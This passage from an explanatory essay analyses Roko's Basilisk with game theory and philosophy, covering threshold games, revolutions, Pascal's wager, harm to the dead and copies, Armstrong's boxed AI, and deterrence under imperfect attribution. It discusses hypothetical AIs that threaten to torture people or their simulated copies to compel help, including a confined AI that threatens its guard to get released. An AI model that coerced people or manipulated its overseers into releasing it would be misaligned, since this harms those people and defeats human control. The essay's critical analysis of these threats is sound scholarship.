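Their opening example has two players who each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. If both players know that θ is 0.3, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes. Now suppose each player sees only a private estimate of θ with a small random error. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's is below 0, so stays out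 too. That makes staying out the better choice at a slightly higher estimate, and so on up to 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from estimates above 1, where investing is always best, and also stops at 0.5. However small the errors are, players invest only if their estimates are above 0.5. When θ is 0.3, both will almost certainly stay out, although each would gain 0.3 if both invested.

In the Basilisk game, people might be unsure how many helpers the AI needs. Someone on the border between refusing and helping doesn't know whether their estimate is higher or lower than other people's, so for them the number of others who will help is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. If the threshold is 60, there is a 40% chance that at least 60 others will help. Refusing then brings an expected loss of 4 and helping a loss of 1, so people help. The same is true for any threshold below about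 90. Private doubts therefore lead to the worse outcome, in which everyone loses 1 by helping to build the AI, when they would have lost nothing if they had all refused.

Morris and Shin show that people need not follow the whole chain of reasoning to end up there. They only have to treat every possible share of helpers as equally likely and choose the best response. The result does need several assumptions:

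- Everyone has the same payoffs.
- Helping becomes more attractive as more people help, and as the AI becomes easier to build.
- The errors in people's private estimates are small.
- Some estimates make helping the best choice whatever the others do, and some make refusing the best choice.

The last assumption matters most. Helping is a person's best choice whatever the others do only if that person thinks the AI may come to exist even if none of the 100 help. If everyone knew that the AI needed help from at least one of them, refusal by all 100 would remain stable, and private doubts could not rule out that outcome. The objection that nobody will suffer if nobody builds the AI is therefore much stronger in a closed group than in a world where outsiders might build it anyway.

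The calculation also assumes that people think only of themselves, which the 2025 blog post admits is a remarkable degree of selfishness. Suppose a person cares about the others as much as about themselves and thinks every number of other helpers is equally likely. There is a 1% chance that exactly 59 others will help, in which case this person's help creates the AI and each of the 40 refusers loses 10. That adds 0.01 × 400 = 4 to the expected loss from helping, bringing it to 5. The expected loss from refusing is only 4, so an altruist refuses.

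Now let the chance that the AI follows through fall from 1 to 0.01. Even if the AI is certain to exist, a refuser can expect to lose only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is less than the cost of helping. Everyone refuses, whatever they think the others will do. For a punishment of 10 and a threshold of 60, selfish people would behave as follows:

| Chance of follow-through (f) | Stable outcomes | What private doubts select |
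|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Universal refusal only | Refusal |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Universal refusal and universal help | Refusal |
| Above 0.25 | Universal refusal and universal help | Help |

People's beliefs about the AI therefore affect their beliefs about each other. Someone who thinks the AI probably would not follow through also has less reason to fear that others will help it. But if the punishment rises from 10 to 1,000 while f, the probability that the AI follows through, stays at 0.01, the expected loss is back to 10 and people help again.

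Talking to each other may not solve the problem. Morris and Shin add a small payoff that each investor receives whenever the other invests. If this payoff is zero or negative, the players can truthfully share their estimates and reach the best outcome. If it is positive, each player wants the other to invest even if that player doesn't plan to invest, so they can no longer be relied on to share truthfully. The same would happen among people frightened of a torturing AI, because a person who secretly intends to help would still like everyone else to refuse. Others would therefore have little reason to believe a promise to refuse.

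Public events can have more influence than private conversations because, as Morris and Shin point out, people learn from public news something about what others are likely to believe as well as about the facts. Yudkowsky's ban showed readers that he, the forum's founder, took the post seriously enough to delete it, and readers could see that others knew this too. The ridicule that followed probably had the opposite effect, because it showed that most people had no intention of helping to build the AI.

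### Rulers who punish those who stayed at home

Revolutions raise a similar problem. Tullock argued in *The paradox of revolution* (1971) that a rational person has little reason to join one. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) gives a simplified version of his model, in which a successful revolution benefits everyone, including people who stayed at home. Joining changes the outcome only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person decides it. Suppose the new regime would be worth 1,000 to someone, their chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 10,000, and they would lose 10 on average by joining. Joining would raise their expected benefit from the revolution by only 0.1, less than the 10 they would lose, so they stay at home.

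Roko's donors were in much the same position. A benevolent AI would help everyone, but one person's donation would hardly affect when it arrived. The economist Mancur Olson proposed solving such problems with "selective incentives", private rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person takes part. The Basilisk's threat is such an incentive. If the revolutionaries have a 20% chance of winning without you, and will do you 100 units of harm if they win and you stayed at home, joining spares you an expected loss of 20 units, which is more than the 10 units of harm you accept by joining.

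A benevolent AI also changes the threshold game. In the original game, people were better off if everyone refused, because the AI did nothing for them. If its existence were worth 5 to each person, everyone would end up with 4 if all helped and 0 if all refused, so the threat would push people towards an outcome they all preferred. Roko's reasoning needs a similar assumption that the AI would benefit the people it threatens.

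Someone has to provide selective incentives. During the Vietnamese revolution, the Viet Minh helped peasants with rents and court cases only if they joined the movement. Courtois and colleagues object that this explains why peasants joined an existing organisation but not how the organisation began, since its first members had to take the risks before anyone could reward them. Roko's AI is an extreme case of this problem, because it cannot punish anyone until people have finished the work that the punishments were supposed to motivate.

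The French Revolution shows how the threat can work when the punishers already exist. *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children* (Rouanet, 2024) argues that revolutionaries can overcome Tullock's paradox by punishing the supporters who contribute least. In September 1793 the National Convention decreed eight days in prison for any woman found without a revolutionary cockade. The authorities would treat a repeat offender as a suspect and jail her until the war ended. Roko's AI would similarly punish people who supported its creation but gave too little.

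Unlike Roko's AI, the revolutionaries behind the Terror punished people whose effort they still needed. Rouanet quotes the historian R. R. Palmer as saying that the success of the Committee of Public Safety undermined it, because the retreat of foreign armies strengthened those who thought the Terror was no longer necessary.

A would-be ruler has other advantages over an AI that does not exist. He can announce what he will do to people who fail to back him, and punish a few of them early to show that he means it. People can find out how he has treated past opponents. After he wins, he still needs people to obey him, so punishing those who did not back him may protect his rule.

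In Apolte (2015), *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, people are more willing to oppose a government when they expect many others to do so, because the government is then less likely to survive and punish them. If expected opposition is above a critical level, opposition grows until everyone has joined. Below that level it dies away, so the government can stay in power by keeping expectations low enough. People in the Basilisk game also join when they expect others to, but for a different reason. The punisher comes to power only if the movement succeeds, so a growing movement makes it more dangerous to stay out rather than safer to join. A government can also influence people's expectations, while Roko's AI depends on whatever people happen to write about it.

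A large number of refusers might also make punishment less credible. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of repression in which punishment hurts the government as well as its victims. Harsher punishments can increase resistance, because a government that loses more by repression is less willing to use it against a large crowd. An AI would have a similar reason to spare millions of people only if it still needed their work.

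Tullock thought that most successful attempts to overthrow a dictator came from high officials who expected personal rewards, such as posts in the new government. The engineers and investors most likely to build an advanced AI resemble those officials more than they resemble a frightened crowd, because they can expect salaries, profits or prestige whether or not the AI ever punishes anyone. The chance that someone builds an advanced AI may therefore be high even if nobody takes the Basilisk argument seriously.

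### Some advanced AI, or one that punishes

Current forecasts give advanced AI a non-negligible chance of arriving this century, so it is hard to dismiss the Basilisk argument on the ground that such machines are science fiction. But the simple calculation depends on the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping, which is a much narrower possibility.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of some advanced AI, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an AI would punish non-helpers. The chance of punishment is then 1 in 20,000. If punishment is a loss of 10, refusing to help has an expected loss of 0.0005, far less than the loss from helping. Someone who took the 50% from a forecast and then assumed that the AI punishes non-helpers by definition would get an expected loss of 5 and decide to help. They would be treating the chance of any advanced AI as the chance of one that punishes. If p0 is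 the chance of any advanced AI, then f has to include the chance that this AI adopts a policy of punishment.

The distinction also makes joint refusal easier. People can avoid the Basilisk and still build advanced AI, as long as they don't build one that punishes non-helpers, and hardly anyone has a reason to prefer that design. The threshold game describes the real world only if people first settle on the punishing design over all the alternatives.

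A defender of the argument can reply that nobody needs to choose the design. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that exists, so an AI with almost any goal might wish that people had helped to create it, and might adopt the policy by itself. That wish is plausible, but getting from it to punishment still requires all the steps examined in earlier sections. A higher p0 also weakens the AI's motive. The likelier an AI is to exist anyway, the more a person has to fear from it, but the less it can gain by frightening people. An AI with a 99.99% chance of existing could raise that chance by at most 0.0001. On section three's figures, even this gain would make the policy worthwhile, so a high p0 does not remove the motive. Such an AI might also value arriving sooner.

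### Opposed demands and Pascal's wager

People can imagine many different AIs, which may want different things. The threat is usually compared to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that a person should live as a believer because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. A standard reply is that another god might exist who punishes believers. With infinite stakes on both sides, the calculation no longer gives an answer.

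Unless the torture never ends, Roko's threat has finite stakes, which makes it more like the Pascal's mugging of section one. With finite stakes, an opposing AI cancels the threat only if it is almost equally likely. Suppose AI A would punish people who did not help it, and AI B would punish people who did help A, with the same severity. Helping A is worthwhile if the difference between the chance of punishment by A and the chance of punishment by B, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the burden of helping. If the chances are 1 in 10,000 for A and 0.8 in 10,000 for B, the harm is 1,000,000 and the burden is 1, the result is 0.00002 × 1,000,000 = 20, so helping is still much better. Refusing would be better if B's chance were within one in a million of A's, but the mere possibility of B does not show that the chances are that close.

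People who take the Basilisk seriously therefore argue that A is more likely than B, because an AI has an obvious reason to want to exist, while an AI that punishes people for helping some other AI seems contrived. Roko's version is also the famous one, and an AI would gain nothing from a threat that nobody had imagined.

The argument about motives is weaker than it looks. If the first superintelligence can prevent any others from arising, then every possible AI that wants to exist has a reason to discourage people from helping its rivals. Imagine ten such AIs, each with a 1% chance of existing and carrying out its threats, and each ready to do 10 units of harm to anyone who did not help it. Someone who helps none of them has an expected loss of 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1. Helping one of them reduces this to 0.9. But if each AI does 2 extra units of harm to anyone who helped a rival, helping one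 adds 9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.18, for a total of 1.08, so the person would have been safer helping nobody, even if helping took no money or effort.

The ten AIs might instead agree to spare anyone who had helped any of them, which would restore the reason to help. Nobody knows whether such different AIs would agree to this. The fame of Roko's version is a better reason to think that its threat is more likely than an obscure one. But that fame has also spread the objections, and most people who have heard of the threat do not intend to help.

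Some proposed solutions to Pascal's mugging deal directly with the size of the threat. One lowers the probability as the claim becomes more extravagant. An AI that does at least a billion units of harm to each victim cannot be more likely than one that does at least a million. If the probability f falls as fast as the punishment P rises, a larger punishment does not increase f × P, and a threat that failed at a punishment of 10 also fails at any larger punishment. But nothing guarantees that f falls that quickly. The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a lower probability to claims that one person can affect vast numbers of others. This gives less protection against Roko's threat, which is aimed at the person making the decision.

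Another proposal is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If nothing could be more than a million times as bad as the burden of helping, nobody would have reason to help when the chance of punishment was below one in a million. But the limit implies that once torture has lasted long enough, another century of it makes almost no difference, which many people will find hard to accept.

Even someone who believes the threat has to know what would count as helping. A donor in 2010 could not tell whether money for Yudkowsky's institute would speed up the creation of a punishing AI, delay it, or lead to a different AI. A different AI might punish people for making that same donation.

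## Punishing people who are dead, or copies of them

Whichever AI arrives, the people it wants to punish may already be dead. Someone who was 40 in 2010 will probably be dead by 2070. The earlier sections apply unchanged to anyone still alive when the AI takes power. If someone has died, the AI can damage only what they left behind, such as their reputation or unfinished projects, unless it can copy them and hurt the copy.

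The chance that the person dies before the AI exists lowers both d and e in the target's inequality. In section one's example, helping was the better choice once f exceeded 1 in 300. If the person has only a 10% chance of living to see the AI, d falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and e from 0.2 to 0.02, so the threshold rises to 1 in 30. A punishment ten times worse would bring it back to 1 in 300. An old person also has a reason to want the AI delayed, because helping makes it more likely to arrive while they are alive, and it could then punish them by mistake even though they helped.

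### Can anything harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out the same reasoning for events after death. If such an event harms people, they must incur the harm at some time. If they incur it while alive, the event must affect the past, and causes do not work backwards. At any other time, they do not exist and so cannot incur it. On this argument, nothing that happens after death can harm anyone.

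Thomas Nagel replied that death is bad because it deprives people of good things, even though they never feel the loss. But by the time the AI exists, death has already deprived its targets of those things. The AI could make matters worse only if it could bring people back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes an imaginary Corpse Reanimator, which moves a dead body's molecules back to where they were before death and restarts its vital activities. If an AI used such a machine only on people who had helped it, Nagel's account implies that everyone else would lose the extra years. Leaving them dead would save resources, so the argument from waste would not apply to that choice, but it would apply to reviving the helpers, just as it applied to Bob rewarding Alice in section two.

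Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher defended posthumous harm more directly. Feinberg held that people's interests can outlive them, so slander can harm a dead person who cared about their reputation. Critics asked whose interests these were once the person had died. In *I Owe It to Her*, Franchitti explains that Pitcher answered by distinguishing the person as they were when alive (the ante-mortem person) from the person as they are in death. For Pitcher, the victim is the ante-mortem person, whose wishes the later event defeats.

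This seems to require backward causation, but Pitcher thought that an event can harm people without changing them. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* gives the example of a daughter who dies in India without her parent's knowledge. Her death harms the parent without changing the parent's body or mind. Luper also believes that some later events harm people while they are alive, without backward causation. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument on Epicurus's side, which combines Parfit's claim that we lose nothing when our past desires go unfulfilled with the observation that the dead have only past desires. For example, someone who wanted at seven to drive trains has lost nothing by working in an office at forty, though that person, unlike the dead, changed their mind.

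Even if Pitcher is right, slandering a 2010 donor in 2070 would at most make it true that the donor was unfortunate in 2010, and would not increase the amount they gave.

Deterrence depends on what people care about when they decide, whichever philosopher is right. Someone who agrees with Epicurus can set P at zero for anything that happens after their death. Heathwood's impression in *Posthumous Harm* (2025) is that most people deny such events can harm them. But people who say this may still write wills and care what their grandchildren think of them, so a threat to their reputation could have some effect.

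The effect has a limit, however, because nothing done after death can cause pain to the person as they were when alive. If ruining a person's reputation is as bad for them as losing 500 units, and helping means losing 1,000, then helping is the worse choice even if the threat is certain to be carried out. This limit also rules out Pascal's mugging, which depends on making the threatened harm large enough to outweigh its low probability. Roko's donors would be especially hard to threaten in this way because the project they cared about was humanity's survival, which a benevolent AI would want to secure however little they had given.

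### What would make a copy worth fearing

A copy might feel pain, so an AI could still threaten to torture a copy of someone who has died. A self-interested person has reason to fear this only if the copy would be conscious, it would be the same person or matter to them as much as their own future, and enough information survives to make it. Someone who puts the chances of these conditions at 50%, 20% and 1%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, should multiply P by 0.001.

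Philosophers disagree about whether a copy could be the same person. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we are human animals and survive only as the same animal, so a computer simulation would be somebody else. Others think that we are minds, or that our survival depends on psychological features. Even reusing a person's atoms, which a simulation would not do, might not be enough for survival. The encyclopedia article says it is far from obvious that a person would survive if a machine took them apart, stored the atoms and later put them back as they were.

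Parfit thought that what matters is psychological continuity rather than survival in this strict sense. Psychological continuity is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to their future self. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a machine that scans and destroys your body on Earth, then builds a replica on Mars from new matter. He also imagines surgeons transplanting each half of your brain into a different body, so that two people wake up remembering your life. He reasoned that you cannot be both people, but the operation does not seem as bad as dying. On this view, you could have as much reason to fear the torture of an accurate copy as to fear your own, whether or not the copy was you.

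But the copy's memories would have to come from the original's experiences. An AI that filled gaps in its records with plausible guesses would create a new person who merely resembled the dead one. Parfit also took seriously what he called the Extreme Claim, that if personal identity consists only in such psychological links, nobody has reason for special concern about their own future. He thought both the claim and its denial were defensible. Anyone who accepts the claim has no self-interested reason to fear the AI.

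Many people would care about a copy of themselves only as much as a stranger. If a stranger's suffering counts for a thousandth of one's own, a punishment of 1,000,000 units counts as 1,000. This is the same amount a person loses by helping in section one, so any doubt about the AI makes refusing the better choice. The AI could threaten a thousand copies, but it would then have to run a thousand copies to carry out the threat.

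### Armstrong's confined AI

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, described a threat that works by making its target unsure whether he is the original. An AI is confined to a computer and can communicate only by text. It tells Dave, who can release it, that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him. It says each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and any copy that also refuses will be tortured for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

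If Dave and n copies have the same experiences, and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, his chance of being a copy is n/(n+1). One copy makes it 50%, nine make it 90%, and a few million make it almost certain. Let P be the harm of being tortured and L the harm that releasing the AI would do to the real Dave. If he is selfish and reasons causally, refusing has an expected loss of n/(n+1) × P, and releasing the AI has an expected loss of L/(n+1). He should therefore release it if n × P is greater than L. If torture and release would be equally bad for him, two copies are enough.

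If Dave is a copy, the AI already exists and will punish him for the choice he is about to make. Someone making the Basilisk argument can use the same idea. A reader who believes that the year is 2010 might be a copy that an AI is running long after the original died. If so, the reader can't take comfort in the possibility that people will never build the AI, because it already exists.

But a copy cannot open the box, and its donations cannot reach the real 2010. The AI benefits only if the original gives in. Armstrong's AI might still influence the original, because Dave is alive and has not yet answered. Roko's AI cannot influence people who are already dead, so running copies of them would be as wasteful as punishing living people. It would probably also take more resources, since each copy needs a simulated mind and a convincing world.

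An AI that judged its policy from before its creation might accept this loss. If making and torturing one copy of every refuser lowered its payoff by 1, then on section three's figures it could make about 9,900 copies of each before the loss outweighed the gain, provided that people's fear depended on whether it would really make the copies. Extra copies soon add little to the chance of being a copy. The first raises that chance from zero to 50%, while going from nine to 99 raises it by only nine percentage points.

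The calculation also assumes that the AI makes the copies whatever the original person decides. If it copies only people who refused, and copies them perfectly, every copy will refuse, so none will escape punishment by giving in. To produce copies that might give in, the AI would have to alter them slightly or copy helpers too.

Dave has other reasons for doubt. He cannot check that any copies exist, and an AI that lied about them could use its computing power for something else. Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that they know to be trustworthy, and this objection does not apply to that AI. The AI also could not easily learn enough about Dave's brain from a text conversation to copy him. If it did know him well enough, it could also predict his answer, and it would have no reason to threaten him if he would refuse.

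### Doubts about equal weighting

The best-known defence of equal weighting uses a similar story. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr. Evil on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has put a duplicate of him in a replica of his battlestation, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. The duplicate is reading the same message. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should surrender.

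To support this, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. According to Elga, whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. With two less controversial premises, this implies that if the researchers had let both wake, each should have put the chance of being Al at 50%.

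Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this reasoning is circular. If Al is 90% confident of being the original before he takes account of who was allowed to wake, the chance that the coin landed heads and he is the original is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So on waking he should raise his estimate for heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he initially gave both identities equal weight, and equal weighting is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still consider equal weighting reasonable when there is no evidence either way, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

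Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that ignorance justifies an exact probability. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same chance, but nobody can say precisely how likely a nuclear attack on an American city is this century. Weatherson thinks being unsure who you are is more like the nuclear case, and would allow a range such as 0.2 to 0.8. He also shows that equal weighting conflicts with a standard rule of probability if there are infinitely many copies. Each copy gets a chance of zero, and these chances add up to zero, although the person is certain to be one of them. On some theories of evidence, which Weatherson does not rely on, an original can have evidence that a duplicate lacks, even though their experiences feel the same.

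If the punishment is 1,000,000 and the demand is 1,000, giving in is the better choice once the chance of being a copy exceeds about 0.1%. A probability between 20% and 80% is far above that, so this range gives a frightened person little help. To refuse on the grounds of being the original, the person would have to be about 99.9% sure of it.

The existence of the copies is easier to doubt. Elga applies equal weighting only within a single possible world, so people cannot use his principle to work out how likely they are to have been copied. Dr. Evil learns of his copy from people who never lie, but readers of Roko's post have no evidence of copies beyond the post itself.

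Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a million chance that a million copies of them exist. We calculated their chance of being a copy for this reference using two methods. The first keeps the reader's estimate, so the chance of being a copy is just under one in a million. The second gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more observers, which raises the chance to 50%. The same methods gave 1/4 and 1/3 for the simulated player in section three. Under the second method, a threatener can make up for an unlikely story by claiming more copies, which is a form of Pascal's mugging.

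Elga was uneasy about one consequence of his view. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own, and arranging for the torture of any that surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". People who fear the Basilisk could similarly hope that a friendly superintelligence will run many more copies of them and reward those that refuse, but the argument from waste counts against these copies too.

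### Victims who have never lived

An AI could avoid the problems of identity and lost information by threatening to create entirely new people and torture them. It would need no data about its target's mind, and the target would not have to wonder whether they were a copy. The threat depends on concern for others, so a purely selfish person could ignore it.

For someone who cares about strangers, the threatened harm can grow without limit. The chance of being a copy never exceeds 1, but the total suffering rises with the number of victims. If each stranger's torture counts as 1,000 units of harm, torturing a million strangers counts as a billion. A follower of Epicurus might object that the victims cannot be worse off, because they would otherwise not have existed. Few people would find that reassuring, since a life of nothing but torture seems bad for whoever lives it.

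Concern for the victims can also be a reason to refuse to help, because the victims will exist only if the AI does. Suppose 1,000 people know of the threat, and the AI, if it exists, will torture one new person for each of them who refuses. If all 1,000 refuse and the AI has a 50% chance of existing, the expected number of victims is 500. If one person helps and raises that chance to 50.1%, the expected number is 0.501 × 999, or about 500.5, which is slightly worse. Helping would reduce the expected number only if it raised the AI's chance of existing by less than about 0.05 percentage points. The threat is therefore most persuasive to compassionate people whose help would make almost no difference to the AI.

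## Punishing people without knowing who they are

Whether the AI punishes living people, copies of the dead or new victims created on someone's account, it first has to sort those who helped from those who did not. In the target's inequality, d is the chance that it punishes a non-helper and e the chance that it punishes a helper. One person's help hardly affects whether the AI exists, so p0 and p1 are nearly equal. Writing p for both gives:

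**f × p × P × (d − e) > c**

Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between d and e. If d is 0.9 and e is 0.1, the threat is 80% as strong as it would be if the AI never made a mistake. If both are 0.9, the threat has no force, because a person who helps is as likely to be punished as one who does not. The table uses section one's figures (c = 1,000, P = 1,000,000 and p = 0.5).

| Non-helpers punished (d) | Helpers punished (e) | Gap | Helping is better once f exceeds |
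|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 1 in 50 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 1 in 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | never |

An AI that punishes only 10% of non-helpers but no helpers makes a stronger threat than one that punishes 95% of non-helpers and 90% of helpers. The AI also doesn't need to name anyone in advance. Readers of Roko's post knew whether they had helped, so they only had to believe that the AI would one day be able to tell whether they had.

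If refusing to help makes someone only slightly more likely to be punished than helping does, a harsher punishment can make up for that small gap, and nobody can be sure that the gap is exactly zero. But the gap could also be negative, because some kinds of help leave evidence that the AI might hold against the helper. In that case, a harsher punishment gives people a stronger reason to refuse.

### What the AI would have to find out

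*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* imagines an AI in 2040 that consults "extensive historical records" to learn who supported its creation. To treat people as Roko described, the AI would need to know several things about each of them:

- Did they know of the argument? Somebody may have read it without commenting, or heard it from a friend.
- Did they help? Donations and jobs leave records, but the AI must also decide whether the work brought it closer.
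- Did they oppose it in secret? An opponent who says nothing looks like someone with no opinion.
- Did they only pretend to help? A person can join a project and do as little as possible, or try to slow it down.
- What could they have done? Roko's demand was for a donor's entire disposable income, so the AI would need to know what each donor could spare.

The second question is the easiest, at least for money. The others depend partly on what went on in people's heads.

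### Why it would pay not to know

Roko's AI would spare people who had never thought of the threat, so ignorance is the safest position. Anyone who reads the argument must either give up 1,000 or risk losing 1,000,000. This gives people a reason not to read the post if they suspect what it contains, and not to pass it on if they care about their friends. But the AI can frighten only people who have heard of the threat, and the exemption discourages people from spreading it.

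The AI could refuse to exempt people who had avoided the argument on purpose. Criminal courts sometimes treat defendants who deliberately avoided learning a fact as though they had known it. But people who turned away from the post usually left no record of doing so, which makes them hard to distinguish from people who never came across it.

The exemption also protects people who read the argument and kept quiet. Suppose 30% of them left some trace of having known, and the AI punishes 90% of those. A silent reader then has a 27% chance of punishment. A donor who gave half their disposable income is easier to condemn, because the donation shows that they knew about existential risk and could afford to give. By Roko's rule they should have given the other half too, so their chance of punishment is 90%. Someone unwilling to give everything would be safer giving nothing, so the threat could reduce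 support for the AI.

### Pretending to help

People who are afraid also have a reason to look more helpful than they are. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of social or political pressure. He used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989. Many citizens had publicly supported governments they privately disliked, so hardly anyone knew how widespread the opposition was.

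A calculation made for this reference shows how easily the Basilisk could have the same effect. Suppose the AI punishes 90% of people who do nothing, 15% of people who pretend to help and 10% of real helpers. Pretending costs 50 and real help costs 1,000. Pretending cheaply removes most of the danger, while real help costs another 950 and lowers the chance of punishment by only five more percentage points. With P at 1,000,000 and p at 0.5, people do nothing if they think f is below about 1 in 7,500, give real help if they think it is above about 1 in 26, and pretend if they think it is in between. If pretending were impossible, they would help once they thought f exceeded 1 in 400.

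Pretended support might still be useful to the AI. In the threshold game of section six, people help when they expect enough others to help, and they cannot tell who is sincere. A crowd of pretenders could persuade someone that the AI was coming and that only real help was safe. But pretenders also make the project look stronger than it is, and some may be opponents who joined to obstruct it.

### When the evidence points to the wrong culprit

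Governments that want to deter cyberattacks also have trouble working out whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender with several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can go wrong in three ways, all of which have happened:

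- It may miss an attack. Iran at first blamed faulty parts and engineering errors when the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges.
- It may blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and suspected Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- It may react to an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

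The Basilisk could make equivalent errors. It could mistake someone who silently refused to help for someone who had never heard of the argument, punish someone who did help, or blame opponents for a delay that nobody caused.

An attacker in this model cares about how much attacking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. If that chance is 70% when it attacks and 20% when it holds back, only the difference of 50 percentage points deters it, which is again the gap between d and e. The common view that deterrence weakens in proportion to the chance of catching the culprit leaves out the chance of retaliation when it holds back.

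When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. Some attackers also try to get someone else blamed. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate those that are aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender is more willing to blame them.

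#### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that better evidence often improves deterrence, for example when it reduces false alarms. But they also give examples where it makes attacks more common.

In one of them, Iran has two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. The rest produce evidence that points to Israel, but so do some Saudi attacks. Other evidence can come only from a Saudi attack. Given the opportunity, Israel attacks 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50% of the time, so when the evidence points to Israel, Israel is responsible 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

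Iran then improves its detection and catches the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. It can no longer be sure that apparently Saudi attacks are Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that seem Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence that they are Israeli falls to about 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

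The other example involves a single attacker, North Korea, and evidence that becomes strictly more informative. American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, though they find it in only some of the attacks. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea attacked. If they don't find it, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm than before they knew to look for it, so they become less willing to retaliate. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

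These results hold only if the punisher minds punishing the wrong party and judges each case on its evidence. A benevolent AI might hesitate in this way, but one that was indifferent to mistakes would not. Suppose the AI punishes only when it is at least 75% sure, and its evidence implicates 90% of non-helpers and 10% of helpers. If half the people who know of the argument help, 90% of those implicated are non-helpers, and the AI can punish them. If the threat persuades 95% to help, only about 32% of those implicated are non-helpers. The AI would then punish nobody on that evidence, and people who foresaw this would have no reason to help, so the threat could not work on everyone.

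A defender can avoid some of this hesitation by committing itself to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more often as a result. Under the best policy, however, the defender retaliates less after some ambiguous evidence than it would without a commitment, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of apparent attacks are false alarms. An AI that chose its policy as if it were deciding before it was created would be in a similar position, and might do best to punish only the clearest cases.

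### Threatening an informant whom nobody can identify

Criminals and corrupt officials often want to frighten people who might report them, but cannot find out who did. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a principal who wants to act on reports about a misbehaving agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the possible informant if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes whenever a report arrives and never otherwise, the agent can infer from an intervention that somebody talked, and can use the threat to punish reporting.

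Take a foreman who steals from his firm and one employee who knows about it. The foreman cannot see whether she has written to head office, but he will do her 10 units of harm if head office sends an auditor. Reporting him is worth 4 to her. If head office audits only after a report, reporting brings her a certain loss of 10, so she stays silent. Now suppose head office sends auditors 50% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one. Reporting raises her chance of suffering the 10 by only 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 3, and she reports him. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

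The informant is protected because her position resembles that of an employee who stayed silent. The drawbacks are that head office must ignore half the reports and carry out some audits at random, and that the foreman may punish a silent employee after a random audit.

People who feared a future AI could protect one another in the same way, by making sure helpers and refusers left similar records. If everyone in a group gave through an anonymous fund, d and e would be equal within the group and the threat would no longer influence its members. Secret ballots work like this, because a voter who cannot prove how they voted is hard to bribe or threaten. But a frightened helper would want to keep a receipt, and if helpers can prove that they gave, the lack of a receipt starts to count as evidence against everyone else.

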